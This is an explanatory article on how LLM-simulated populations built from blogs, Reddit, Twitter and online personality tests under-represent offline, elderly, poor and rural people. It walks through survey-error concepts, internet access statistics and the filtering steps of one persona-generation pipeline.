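# Who is missing from blogs and online personality tests, and what this does to simulated populations

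## Simulated populations and the online data they are built from

A simulated population is a large set of personas, played by language models, that together answer questions or behave roughly as a real population would. A persona is a short description of one person, such as a retired bus driver of 71 who lives alone, distrusts banks and follows the local football club. A researcher gives the model this description with a question, records the reply, and repeats this for each persona. A few thousand replies together look like an opinion poll. This method is cheaper and faster than surveying real people, who can take weeks to recruit and interview, while a model can work through a thousand personas within hours.

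Many simulations imitate a survey. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American household survey, on 52 questions about attitudes. *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) matches personas to individual people who had filled in a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs. Other researchers want to experiment on simulated populations before involving real people. *Synonymix* (Chen and Kumar, 2026) describes population-scale models as tools for studying collective behaviour and testing interventions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SocioVerse*, offer templates for questionnaires, interviews, behavioural experiments such as cooperation games, and social media exchanges. They hope such tools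 will help predict the effects of policy changes and public health crises.

The result of a simulation depends heavily on which personas it includes. Zhang and colleagues simulated the American presidential election state by state, with an electorate whose make-up followed census and election-survey figures. When they gave the personas a random make-up instead, the typical error in a state's vote share rose from 3–5 percentage points to 32–39, depending on the model. This gap probably overstates the benefit of matching, because the matched attributes included party and ideology, which largely determine how people vote. Still, both runs used the same models and differed only in the mix of personas.

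### From ten million profiles to eight billion

SocioVerse draws its personas from a pool of about 10 million social media users, with roughly 1 million from X and 9.2 million from Rednote, a Chinese platform for lifestyle posts. The pool includes about 71 million of their posts, which are digital traces, or records that people leave by using online services. For the election trial, Zhang and colleagues ran about one persona for every thousand US residents. Their other two trials used 20,000 personas to simulate reactions to the release of ChatGPT and 16,000 to simulate household spending in China.

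The largest set of personas so far appeared in August 2026. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.3 billion persona records, each with room for 1,290 attributes, from age bracket to taste in music. According to its web page, the aim is to create one synthetic profile for every person on Earth, and simulation is a tool for exploration rather than a replacement for real people.

About 2.2 million of these records, fewer than three in ten thousand, derive from a biography or from something a person wrote or answered. A program generated the rest by drawing one attribute after another. For example, it might draw an age bracket, then a level of education that is plausible for that age. Published statistics supplied many of the probabilities. Li and colleagues released just under a million records to the public, of which 599,847 have a human origin and 400,000 are synthetic. In their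 own experiments, they ran 18,189 trials across eight tasks, most of which used about a thousand personas per model.

The number of profiles in storage is separate from the number that a model ever plays, and readers can't tell from either number who is included. Nine in ten of SocioVerse's users come from a single Chinese platform, and a pool ten times as large from the same platform would have the same gaps.

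### Posts, personas and a personality test

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, first published in September 2025 and since revised) describes the pipeline used as the running example from here on, because its steps are explicit and its source data are well known. The pipeline starts from a seed corpus of about 136 million texts from blogs, Reddit and Twitter. After several rounds of filtering, a language model condenses each author's remaining texts into a persona of at most a hundred words, which yields more than 160,000 personas. A model then answers a 50-item personality test as each persona. The items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free collection of questionnaire items, and measure the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. In the final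 step, called distribution matching, Hu and colleagues compare these answers with those of a reference sample of just over a million people who took the same test online, and select a set of personas, 5,000 by default, whose answers have a similar distribution.

Researchers who want personas from a particular group, such as American teenagers or residents of Hong Kong, can add a step. A search model finds the closest personas in the selected set, and a language model rewrites them to fit the group. In one published example, a young adult from Penticton, Canada, who starts her day with yoga and struggles with an early work schedule, becomes a 16-year-old Californian on the school track team.

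Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that both the seed corpus and the reference sample "reflect internet-accessible populations" and underrepresent people with little online presence. They add that the test-takers chose to take part and answered in English, and that nobody can reliably recover an attribute that an author never mentioned in a post.

People can be missing from both the posts used to build personas and the online personality tests used to select them. Suppose a retired bus driver has never posted anything online. No persona will be based on him. If he has never taken an online personality test either, the reference sample has no answers from him for the personas to match, so the selection step won't show that anyone is missing. A rewriting step could produce a persona with his age and occupation, but it would be based on someone else's posts.

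### Undercoverage and self-selection in a small district

Survey researchers have names for what happens to the bus driver, and an invented example can introduce them. In a district of 1,000 adults, the council wants to know how many rely on the last bank counter. The 1,000 adults are the target population, the people the council wants to learn about. Of the 800 who use the internet, 240 (30%) rely on the counter, as do 180 (90%) of the 200 who don't use the internet. The true answer is therefore 420 out of 1,000, or 42%.

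The council puts a questionnaire on its website, so the 200 adults who are offline cannot answer it. This is undercoverage, in which part of the target population has little or no chance of entering the data. Even if every internet user replied, the council would find 30%, and running the questionnaire longer or designing a better page would not bring the figure closer to 42%.

In practice only 100 people reply, and they are the ones who care. Perhaps 60 of them rely on the counter, because the threat of closure annoys its users most, so the poll gives the council a figure of 60%. This is self-selection, where people enter the data by choice rather than by random draw. The two faults happen to bias the result in opposite directions here. If 42 of the 100 had been counter users, the poll would have matched the true figure by luck, and nobody could have told this from the replies.

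The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The council draws 100 names at random from the register of all adults and sends someone to each door, so every adult, online or not, has a one in ten chance of being selected. If everyone selected answers, the result will typically be about five points away from 42%, and the council can work out the likely size of that error from the number of people drawn. It cannot do this for the website poll, because the chances of selection are unknown for 800 people and zero for the other 200.

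Like the website poll, a seed corpus of blogs leaves out people who are offline and includes only those who chose to write. An online personality test similarly includes only people who are online and chose to take it.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Papers on simulated populations often call their data or personas "representative". Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. Their review, *Missing the Margins*, adopts the description of "representative" as a "suitcase word", one that people use widely and define in several ways. Three of its meanings matter here, and a data set can satisfy one but not another.

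The first is that the sample's shares match the population's, so if 20% of the population is over 65, 20% of the sample is too. The council could achieve this by picking 100 of its 800 internet users whose ages and sexes match the register. Its estimate of how many people rely on the counter would still be too low if, at every age, people who are online rely on it less than people who are not.

"Representative" can also refer to range, meaning that a sample includes every kind of person in the population, in whatever proportions. Sen and colleagues quote a definition of this kind from linguistics, which requires a sample to cover the full variability of a population. A few visits to the parish hall would add offline residents to the council's poll and widen its range, but nobody would know how much weight to give their answers.

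The last meaning is that the sample supports correct estimates of what the researcher wants to know. The draw from the register does this for the bank counter, even if it lacks full range. If three adults in the district are blind, a draw of 100 names will miss all three more than seven times in ten. This hardly affects the overall figure, but the draw would usually be useless for a study of how blind people bank.

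In the public release of MatrAIx, the people with the best claim to represent a population have some of the least detailed profiles. Li and colleagues say that their human sources do not represent the population. Almost nine in ten of the human-derived records come from Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviewers and software developers who answered a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow. Another 63,532 come from the General Social Survey, which selects households at random, but those profiles draw on only 18 survey variables, and their remaining fields are empty.

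To correct the balance, Li and colleagues chose the 400,000 synthetic records so that the whole release comes close to published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the million records should be rural, but only 60,000 of the 600,000 human-derived ones are. Then 340,000 of the synthetic records have to be rural, and 85% of the rural records in the release are synthetic. The release also matches the published figures only as closely as the available records allow, and only for each attribute separately, so the shares of old people and of rural people can both be correct while the share of old rural people is wrong.

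A small part of the same release, 355 volunteers who answered the MatrAIx questionnaire themselves, has the opposite profile. Of those who gave the relevant detail, 33% live in rural areas, 62% place themselves in the low or lower-middle socioeconomic bands, and about 16% are 65 or older. That range is wide for so small a group, and much wider than one would expect from a set of bloggers. But the volunteers came through social media posts and university email lists, and nobody verified their answers. Li and colleagues do not know how likely each kind of person was to respond, so they conclude that they cannot justify any population weights and report the group unweighted. The data also cannot show whether the rural volunteers, who were reached by a post or an email, resemble rural people who use neither social media nor email.

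The accuracy of estimates from a simulated population depends on the model as well as the sample. Li and colleagues had three models play identical groups of personas viewing the same product page. The share that chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% depending on the model, and even with a perfect set of personas, a company could not have known which figure to believe.

It also matters which population a model is said to represent. In the review by Sen and colleagues, 75 of the 211 papers named no target population, and 45% of those concluded that language models represent people well, compared with 22% of the 54 papers that explicitly studied the United States. The papers differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that leaving the population unnamed leads to more favorable conclusions. But a claim that a model represents people well is hard to refute if it doesn't specify which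 people.

Hu and colleagues call their million test-takers "a representative reference for real-world personality distributions" and use them as a proxy for the distribution of traits across the world, though an appendix describes the same people as self-selected and online. The respondents come from 223 countries and regions, so the sample is geographically broad, but this does not establish that groups appear in the right proportions or that estimates from the sample would be correct. The selection step brings the personas close to the test-takers, but how closely they match the world's population depends on how much the test-takers resemble everyone else.

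## Who is offline, and who is online but publishes little

Writing a persona from someone's posts requires that the person have internet access, use it regularly and publish something strangers can read. Each requirement excludes some people, and those excluded at the later steps often resemble those excluded earlier.

### Two billion people without access

The standard worldwide figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In November 2026, it estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). Internet use differs most by national income, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in towns and cities and 63% in rural areas. It is 79% among men and 74% among women.

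ITU reports that 86% of people aged 15 to 24 are online, compared with 74% of everyone else. The second group includes schoolchildren and 40-year-old office workers as well as people of 85, so the comparison shows very little about internet use in old age.

How much this matters for a simulation depends on the target population. ITU estimated in its 2025 edition that 96% of offline people live in low- and middle-income countries. A simulation of the whole world therefore has to account for a much larger share of offline people than a simulation of Sweden.

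All of these numbers are partly modelled. Relatively few countries run household surveys on internet use, mainly because of the cost, and results can take two years or more to appear (ITU, 2025). ITU fills the gaps with models based on mobile subscriptions, prices and national income. Where a country reports only a national total, ITU estimates the urban and rural shares from comparable countries.

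This makes it risky to read the difference between two editions as a trend. A year earlier, ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) put internet use at 85% among urban residents and 58% among rural residents. A real three-point fall in urban use within a year is unlikely, so revised data probably explain much of the change. The same caution applies to low-income countries, where the estimate rose from 23% to 32%. The order of the groups is the same in both editions, but the size of the gaps is uncertain by several percentage points.

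The definition of an internet user is also broad. According to Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026), ITU counts anyone who went online in the last three months, so a man who made one video call on his daughter's phone ten weeks ago is included.

### The offline minority in a rich country

In rich countries the people who remain offline are a small and unusual group. The Pew Research Center found in *7% of Americans don't use the internet. Who are they?* (2021) that 25% of American adults aged 65 and over were offline. The share was 14% in households with incomes below $30,000 a year and about 1% in those above $75,000. A separate Pew survey from the same year found that 15% of disabled adults never went online, three times the share among other adults. These surveys are five years old and the shares have probably fallen since, but age, poverty and disability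 are likely to remain the main dividing lines.

Living in a rural area mattered much less. Pew found no significant difference between rural and other Americans in whether they went online. This fits ITU's 2025 estimate that urban people were about 1.1 times as likely as rural people to be online in high-income countries, compared with almost three times as likely in low-income countries. Rural residence is therefore a strong marker of who is missing in a low-income country such as Ethiopia and a weak one in the United States, at least before considering who publishes.

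### From access to regular use

Most people in poorer countries go online by phone. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report by the GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, uses surveys from 15 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers visited homes during 2024 and spoke to about 1,000 adults in most of these countries. They asked whether people owned a phone, knew that phones could connect to the internet, had used mobile internet in the last three months, used it daily, and did at least three different things with it each day.

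In rural Nigeria, 90% of adults have a mobile phone and 78% know about mobile internet, but only 39% own a phone that can connect to it. Adults in Nigerian towns are more than twice as likely as rural adults to use mobile internet at all (61% against 28%) or every day (53% against 23%), and nearly five times as likely to use it daily for three or more activities (38% against 8%).

The following figures from the same survey show how much countries differ. Each is a percentage of all adults.

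| Country | Area | Use mobile internet | Use it daily | Three or more activities daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Urban | 44 | 30 | 16 |
| | Rural | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Nigeria | Urban | 61 | 53 | 38 |
| | Rural | 28 | 23 | 8 |
| Egypt | Urban | 71 | 65 | 36 |
| | Rural | 52 | 49 | 32 |
| India | Urban | 54 | 51 | 42 |
| | Rural | 47 | 45 | 35 |
| Mexico | Urban | 87 | 82 | 73 |
| | Rural | 73 | 65 | 55 |

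GSMA says the gap between urban and rural internet use widens at each stage, which is broadly right. In 13 of the 15 countries, the relative gap is larger for varied daily use than for any use at all, and Nigeria is one of the more severe cases. Egypt and Indonesia are exceptions because many urban people there who go online every day do only one or two things.

The survey was done door to door to find people who are offline, but it probably still understates the losses because it missed some of those most likely to be offline. Interviewers did not go to very remote or unsafe areas, and in Ethiopia they left out regions with 27% of the population because of conflict.

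Part of the drop between access and regular use comes from borrowed phones. In Pakistan, 35% of the women who use mobile internet rely on someone else's phone, compared with 6% of the men. Among Pakistani women who own an internet-enabled phone, 91% go online every day, compared with 54% of those who only borrow one. In rural Ethiopia, 22% of users depend on borrowed phones. People who borrow a phone have little privacy and perhaps half an hour in the evening, so they can answer a message but can hardly keep a blog.

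### From regular use to public writing

People online mostly talk to people they know and watch things. In its companion report on usage, GSMA found that the most common activities were instant messaging, voice calls, video calls, social media, online video and other entertainment, each of which 83% to 89% of mobile internet users had tried, on average. The average for social media was 89%, ranging from 75% in Pakistan to 97% in Mexico and the Philippines.

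The survey figure overstates the raw material available for personas because it counts anyone who has used social media on a phone at least once, including people who only scroll and people who post only for a closed circle of relatives. Someone can write hundreds of messages a week in a family group chat, none of which a researcher could collect.

According to ITU's *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025), at least three-quarters of internet users had basic communication skills in every country that reported on them. Rural and urban users barely differ in these skills, but rural users lag well behind in digital content creation. ITU identifies education as the strongest predictor of skills overall. However, only 48 countries supplied comparable data, and ITU infers a skill from whether a person has recently done something that requires it, so a low score may reflect a lack of interest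 as much as a lack of ability. Content creation is also a wider category than publishing, since it includes making documents that no stranger ever sees.

In *The Digital Production Gap* (2011), the sociologist Jen Schradie pooled Pew surveys of more than 41,000 American adults from 2000 to 2008 to study who produces public content online, in ten forms ranging from blogs and websites to discussion forums. College graduates were about one and a half times as likely to blog as people whose education ended with high school, and about three times as likely to post a rating or comment. Schradie attributes much of the class gap to control over the means of production. People who have a computer at home and can go online at work, without needing permission or facing time limits, produce more than people who depend on a library terminal.

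People of lower social class were less likely to be online and, once online, less likely to publish. Race did not follow the same pattern. In *The Trend of Class, Race, and Ethnicity in Social Media Inequality* (2012), Schradie found that Black Americans who were online were more likely to blog than their white counterparts, even though Black Americans were less likely to have access in the first place. Researchers therefore cannot assume that each group publishes in proportion to its access.

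Eszter Hargittai, a sociologist who studies internet skills, found similar differences among people with nearly equal access. She and Gina Walejko surveyed 1,060 first-year students at an American university for *The Participation Divide* (2008). Students whose parents had more schooling were more likely to create work such as writing, music or video. Men were more likely than women to put their work online, but that difference disappeared when Hargittai and Walejko controlled for internet skill.

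The choice of platform also affects who is represented. Hargittai's *Potential Biases in Big Data* (2020) used a 2016 survey of 1,512 American adults to compare users and non-users of various social network sites. People with more education, higher incomes or better internet skills were more likely to be on several of the sites. Platform use differs even more by age. In Pew's *Social Media Use in 2021*, 36% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used Reddit, compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. Hu and colleagues drew their seed corpus partly from Reddit and Twitter.

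Members of a platform seldom post equally often. Another Pew study from 2021 found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by that group. Many of the others read the site but wrote little. Twitter has since changed its name, its owner and many of its users, so the split may no longer hold, but a random sample of posts will still come mostly from heavy posters. Sampling authors instead helps, but only if each author has written enough to pass the later filters.

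People who are able to post may have good reasons not to. When GSMA asked mobile internet users what stops them from using it more, safety came first among urban users, who worried chiefly about scams, fraud and the theft of personal information. Among rural users, cost came first and safety second. Safety worries were most common in Mexico and the Philippines, where mobile internet use is also highest, perhaps because people who spend more time online encounter more fraud. Writing under their own names makes these users more exposed to the risks they fear.

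Language is another obstacle. Of the more than four million mobile apps in the main stores, 70% are available in English and about 15% in Spanish, the next most common language. Japanese, Indonesian and Mandarin are the only languages in the top ten that come from outside Europe. A farmer who speaks only Hausa has less to read online and a smaller audience to write for, and a corpus of English posts will leave out anything she does write.

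### Rural, elderly and poor people drop out for different reasons

Lack of network coverage is no longer the main reason rural people are offline. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92% of people but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. Areas with coverage can still have poor connections, and rural users in Egypt, Ethiopia and Pakistan name slow or patchy service as the main thing that keeps them from using the internet more.

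Many villagers have also never heard that a phone can go online. In rural Rwanda, 48% of adults don't know this, twice the share in towns. Among Ethiopians who knew about mobile internet but didn't use it, 22% in the countryside gave difficulty with reading and writing as their main reason, compared with 3% in towns, though the samples were small. In rural Pakistan, 14% named their family's disapproval.

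Migration to cities may widen the urban-rural gap in internet use. ITU's *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024) suggests that people who leave take their skills with them, which lowers internet use among those who stay. If so, a blogger in the capital who writes about the village where she grew up does not represent her former neighbours well.

**Elderly people.** An old person may have money, live in a city and own a good phone, and still see no reason to go online. In 2013, Pew asked offline Americans for their main reason for not using the internet. Of those asked, 34% said that it was not relevant to them, 32% that it was hard or frustrating to use, and only 19% mentioned the cost. The respondents were adults of all ages, but a large part of them were older people. Failing eyesight, stiff fingers, having no one to help and having retired before a job required a computer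 probably also make the internet harder for older people to use.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner, because surveys there seldom separate the old from the middle-aged. GSMA found that people over 35 were more likely than younger people to name literacy and digital skills as their main barrier, and that in most countries they did fewer things online. But these findings group everyone over 35 together, so they are weak evidence about people of 75.

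**Poor people** often can't get online because phones cost too much. Across low- and middle-income countries, GSMA puts the cheapest internet-enabled handset at about $54, or 16% of an average monthly income. For the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa, it costs 87% of a month's income. More than half of the Kenyans who knew about mobile internet but didn't use it gave the cost of a handset as their main reason. In India only 7% did, and difficulty with reading and writing was a more common answer, so cheaper phones would help more in Kenya.

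The cost of data limits what poor people do online. ITU found that a basic monthly data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, five times the worldwide median. The average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 GB a month, about a sixth of the figure in high-income countries. Text needs little data, but people with a small allowance have less opportunity to browse a forum, learn how it works and start posting. Poverty also leaves people less time. In rural Uganda, lack of time was the third most common main reason for not using mobile internet.

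### When one person belongs to all three groups

Each step from internet access to publishing loses some of the people who passed the previous one, so the losses compound. In rural Nigeria, 28% of adults use mobile internet, about 82% of those users go online daily, and about 35% of the daily users do three or more things online, which leaves about 8% of adults.

No survey follows poor, elderly villagers all the way to public writing, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the gaps at each step multiply. Of 100 young, well-paid city residents, 95 are online, 90% of those use the internet regularly, and 20% of the regular users write in public, so about 17 leave public text. Of 100 poor villagers over 70, 50 are online, 60% of those use the internet regularly, and 5% of the regular users write in public, which leaves 1.5. The villagers are less than a tenth as likely to leave public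 text, although the largest gap at any single step is a factor of four. If they were 5% of the population and everyone else behaved like the city residents, fewer than one public writer in 200 would be a poor, elderly villager.

The effects of being rural, old and poor on internet access overlap, so multiplying them as if they were separate would count some of the disadvantage twice. Villagers, for example, are offline partly because they are poor. In Bangladesh, 44% of urban and 30% of rural adults use mobile internet, but among smartphone owners the figures are 95% and 85%, so much of the rural gap there is associated with not owning a smartphone.

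Disadvantages can also reinforce each other. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that the gap between men and women tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in urban ones. Multiplying the average penalty for women by the average penalty for villagers would therefore underestimate the loss among rural women. Researchers need figures for each combination of disadvantages, but hardly any exist for poor, elderly villagers.

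### Whether rising access will solve the problem

The gap in internet access is narrowing and might close by itself. ITU estimates that the share of people online rose from a revised 74% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, and its ratio of women to men online has improved. By the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people were using mobile internet, according to GSMA Intelligence's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity*. The age gap should also narrow over time, since people now in their fifties will bring decades of internet use into retirement. This is a strong argument about access among the elderly in rich countries.

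Elsewhere, people are coming online slowly. *Τεχνολογία* (2026), from the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr, reports that about 160 million people began using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. GSMA expects that, at current rates, everyone who already lives within reach of mobile broadband will not be online for more than 30 years. Awareness of mobile internet tends to stall once 70–80% of a country's adults have heard of it. In September 2026, GSMA warned that smartphone component costs were rising sharply, which will hit first-time buyers hardest.

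As the offline group shrinks, it may become less like everyone else. When half of a country is offline, many of those people are ordinary adults who will buy a phone in a few years. By the time only 7% are offline, most of them face several obstacles to getting online, and the online population is a worse guide to them. The total error from leaving them out may well fall because there are fewer of them, but that does little to help a study of the offline group itself.

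The larger weakness of the argument is that people who gain access don't automatically start publishing. If the retired bus driver buys a smartphone tomorrow and joins his family's group chat, ITU will count him as an internet user, but a researcher collecting public posts will still find nothing by him. New users in poorer countries are coming online when messaging and video dominate, and the last people to come online tend to have less schooling than the first. A seed corpus of blog posts also reflects the access gaps of the years in which people wrote them, however many others have come online since.

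## How blogs and public posts are turned into a set of people

The oldest texts in Hu and colleagues' seed corpus come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006), made for research on how age and gender affect writing. It holds 681,288 posts by 19,320 people who kept blogs on blogger.com in August 2004, an average of about 35 posts and 7,250 words per person.

The bloggers fall into three age groups, with 8,240 aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 aged 33 to 47. More than four in five were under 28, and nobody gave an age above 47. People aged 18 to 22 and 28 to 32 are also missing, probably because gaps make the groups easier to compare. Each group contains equal numbers of men and women because Schler and colleagues selected the blogs that way, so the split can't be used to estimate what share of bloggers in 2004 were women. The bloggers stated their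 own ages, so a few may have been older than they claimed.

These choices suit a study of writing style, but they cause problems when researchers reuse the corpus to create personas. The retired bus driver, who is 71 today, was 49 in 2004, so he would have been two years too old to be included even if he had blogged every evening. A 13-year-old from the corpus is now about 35, but a persona based on her posts is still a schoolgirl who has never owned a smartphone.

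### From 136 million texts to 160,000 personas

An earlier version of the paper by Hu and colleagues named this corpus as the only source of its more than 160,000 personas, far more than 19,320 bloggers could supply at one each. The current version adds 47.2 million Reddit submissions and 88.1 million tweets, which make up most of the total.

All three sets come from a larger collection that Lei, Wang and colleagues built to train a language model to imitate individual people (*HumanLLM*, 2026). Several researchers worked on both projects, and the filters are nearly the same. Simple rules first delete texts that are too short or too impersonal. Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B then cleans the remaining texts and labels each one for quality and harmfulness. The same model writes a persona from each author's surviving texts, and a second model scores the persona.

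| | Blogs | Reddit | Twitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts collected | 681,000 | 47,200,000 | 88,100,000 | 135,981,000 |
| Left after rules and cleaning | 500,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 6,200,000 |
| Left after quality and harm labels | 368,000 | 2,800,000 | 673,000 | 3,841,000 |
| Personas written | 41,607 | 102,861 | 75,243 | 219,711 |
| Personas kept | 30,738 | 75,661 | 54,010 | 160,409 |

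About 54% of the blog posts pass the text filters, compared with 6% of the Reddit submissions and less than 1% of the tweets. The blogs, which include no one over 47, therefore supply 19% of the personas but only 0.5% of the texts.

The number of personas is also a poor estimate of the number of people behind them. The table gives 41,607 blog authors at the stage where the model writes personas, more than twice the 19,320 in the corpus. Perhaps the processing split some blogs into several "users". There are 30,738 blog personas, at least 11,400 more than there would be if each blogger had only one.

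The Twitter figures are uncertain in a different way. Hu and colleagues describe the tweets as coming from 100 million users. The public data set they used, *twitter100m_tweets*, contains 88,084,332 tweets, and the accompanying list of accounts by enryu43, *twitter100m_users*, has 145,842 entries. If the two files cover the same accounts, each account wrote about 600 of the tweets on average, which would make these busy accounts. The documentation doesn't explain how the accounts were chosen.

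### A name for each error

Survey researchers classify errors by the step that causes them, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies the same approach to digital traces. It separates measurement errors, where the data describe the people in them inaccurately, from representation errors, where the data contain the wrong mix of people.

Using Blogger, Reddit and Twitter as sources leads to platform coverage error, the mismatch between a platform's users and the target population. This error includes leaving out people who are offline and, in effect, members who only read.

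User selection error arises when researchers collect data from only part of a platform. The Reddit data cover 50 forums, and more than a fifth of the submissions come from three of them, two about video games and one about building computers. A gardening forum supplies 1.5%. A woman who writes only in a forum for her home town, or for people who care for a sick parent, is left out before researchers filter the data.

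In TED-On's terms, deleting texts can cause trace reduction error, and deleting authors can cause user reduction error. User augmentation error means that researchers have attached wrong details to a person, which can happen when a model writes the persona. Adjustment error, the last in the sequence, comes from attempts to correct the mix of people afterwards, such as matching personas to a personality test.

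Some of these deletions are necessary. A model can infer almost nothing about an author from a three-word tweet, and a set of personas based on advertisements and automated accounts would be useless. But a rule that improves the average persona can still make the set less like the target population. Hu and colleagues publish their counts by platform, not by age, sex or income, so the size of each loss is known, but most of what follows about who is lost is inferred.

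### English, length and the first person

The cleaning step removes text that isn't in English, and the model is instructed to give posts full of non-English words a low quality rating. This excludes a farmer who speaks only Hausa, and it probably makes people who mix languages less likely to be included. If a Nigerian writer switches between English and Yoruba, the model may delete half of her story and then give the rest a low rating because too little is left.

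The length rule requires Reddit posts and tweets to have at least 300 characters, or roughly 50 to 60 words. For blogs, Lei and colleagues report the same minimum, but Hu and colleagues report 30 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), or a little over 20 words. Both papers report the same number of surviving blog posts, so one description is probably wrong. Either rule probably excludes people who write a line or two at a time, for example because they type on a small phone, had little schooling or are using a second language.

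An ordinary tweet in plain words cannot meet the 300-character minimum, because X limits posts to 280 characters, according to its developer guide, *counting characters*. Yet 1.7 million tweets remained after the rules and cleaning were applied. Some may be long posts by paying subscribers, who could write up to 4,000 characters and later 10,000, according to TweetDelete's *Twitter Character Count*. Others may have qualified because they contained text that X counts differently. For instance, X counts any link as 23 characters, so a tweet could exceed 300 if the data set stored the full address. The cleaning step would then delete the link and leave a text well below the minimum.

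If subscribers wrote most of the surviving tweets, the rule selected people who were willing and able to pay for a social media account. Subscribers seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pipeline produced personas for 75,243 Twitter users, about half the number of accounts on the list. If tweets survived because of their links and symbols, the rule selected for something that has little to do with how much the users revealed about themselves. Either way, someone who writes short, plain tweets has almost no chance of being turned into a persona.

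Blog posts must also contain a first-person pronoun, such as "I" or "my". This rule removes copied articles and recipes, but it may also remove people who write about their village, trade or faith without mentioning themselves. *Mining the Blogosphere*, by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, analysed more than 140 million words from blogs. It found that the main difference by age and gender was that older bloggers and men wrote more about the outside world, while younger bloggers and women wrote more about themselves. The rule should therefore remove more posts by older bloggers and men. The effect is probably small, because most posts of any length contain an "I" and the corpus already had no bloggers over 47.

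### Votes, comments and the sixth post

The filter keeps a Reddit submission only if it has a score of at least two and at least two comments. A submission starts with a score of one, so at least one other reader has to upvote it, or more if anyone downvotes it. This removes a lot of spam, but it probably also removes newcomers who don't know a forum's customs, people who post while most American users are asleep, and people with views that the forum dislikes. It is also likely to exclude lonely people whose posts nobody answers, who would be valuable personas for a study of loneliness.

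Votes can influence what people write. In TED-On's terms, this is a platform affordances error, because the site's design affects the behaviour that researchers record. Users who expect a hostile reaction may keep an opinion to themselves, so even the people who remain in the data may seem more conventional than they are.

After filtering, Hu and colleagues discard every author with fewer than six texts left. This minimum gives the model enough material for a description, but it turns modest differences in how often posts survive into large differences in who is included. Suppose a fluent blogger has written ten posts, each with an independent 54% chance of surviving, the average for the blog corpus. The chance that at least six survive is about 48%. Suppose another blogger has also written ten posts, but each is a third less likely to survive, perhaps because his English is weaker. Each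 of his posts then has a 36% chance, and his chance of keeping at least six is only about 11%, which makes him less than a quarter as likely as the first blogger to become a persona.

The rule hardly affects people who write a lot. The fluent blogger, with the corpus average of 35 posts, is almost certain to keep six. At the average survival rate for tweets, a Twitter user would need to post nearly 800 times to keep six. Survival rates vary between authors, so these figures illustrate how the rule works and do not estimate its effect.

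It is also unclear how the six-post rule relates to the published author counts. Hu and colleagues take these counts from Lei and colleagues, who say the filters require several records per user. Lei and colleagues don't mention a minimum of six for these platforms.

### Harmful posts and good stories

The model also removes posts it classifies as harmful, including anything that involves violence, pornography or a breach of privacy. The instructions do not distinguish threats of violence from accounts by people who have suffered it. A teenager who writes about a shooting on his street, or a woman who describes being beaten by her husband, could lose the posts that explain the most about their lives. The published figures combine this filter with the quality filter, so they do not show how many posts this one removed.

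Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the effect of a cruder filter, which deleted every page containing a banned word from a large collection of web pages. It removed pages in African American English and in English associated with Hispanic writers at several times the rate of pages in white American English. A modern language model reads whole posts and should make fewer such mistakes than a word list. Hu and colleagues could run their filter on posts from writers of known background to test whether it treats the dialects equally.

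The model rates the quality of each post as high, medium or low, and only posts rated high are kept. A high rating requires detailed events, social behaviour, or the author's thoughts and feelings. A post that mentions these things without enough context to form a complete story is rated medium. Together with the harm filter, this step removes 26% of the remaining blog posts, 30% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the tweets. The rating favours people who can tell a story to strangers. A post like "back hurts again, no work today" reveals a good deal about its author's life, but the model would probably rate it medium.

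### Whose writing passes as good

Studies of the filters that companies use to select training text show more directly whose writing is selected. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The filter gave higher scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and websites popular on Reddit. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, where the writers are of similar age and the type of text is the same.

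The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from a wealthier, more educated and more urban area. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores did not match other signs of quality, such as whether a news source was factual or a book had won a literary prize. So better writing alone can't explain the filter's preference for text from wealthy urban areas.

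The evidence about GPT-3's filter applies only in part to the one used by Hu and colleagues. They ask their model to look for personal experience, which a student in a poor rural district can supply as well as anyone, so their filter might be fairer. But it might still select for the same fluent, standard English, and only a test on writers of known background could settle this.

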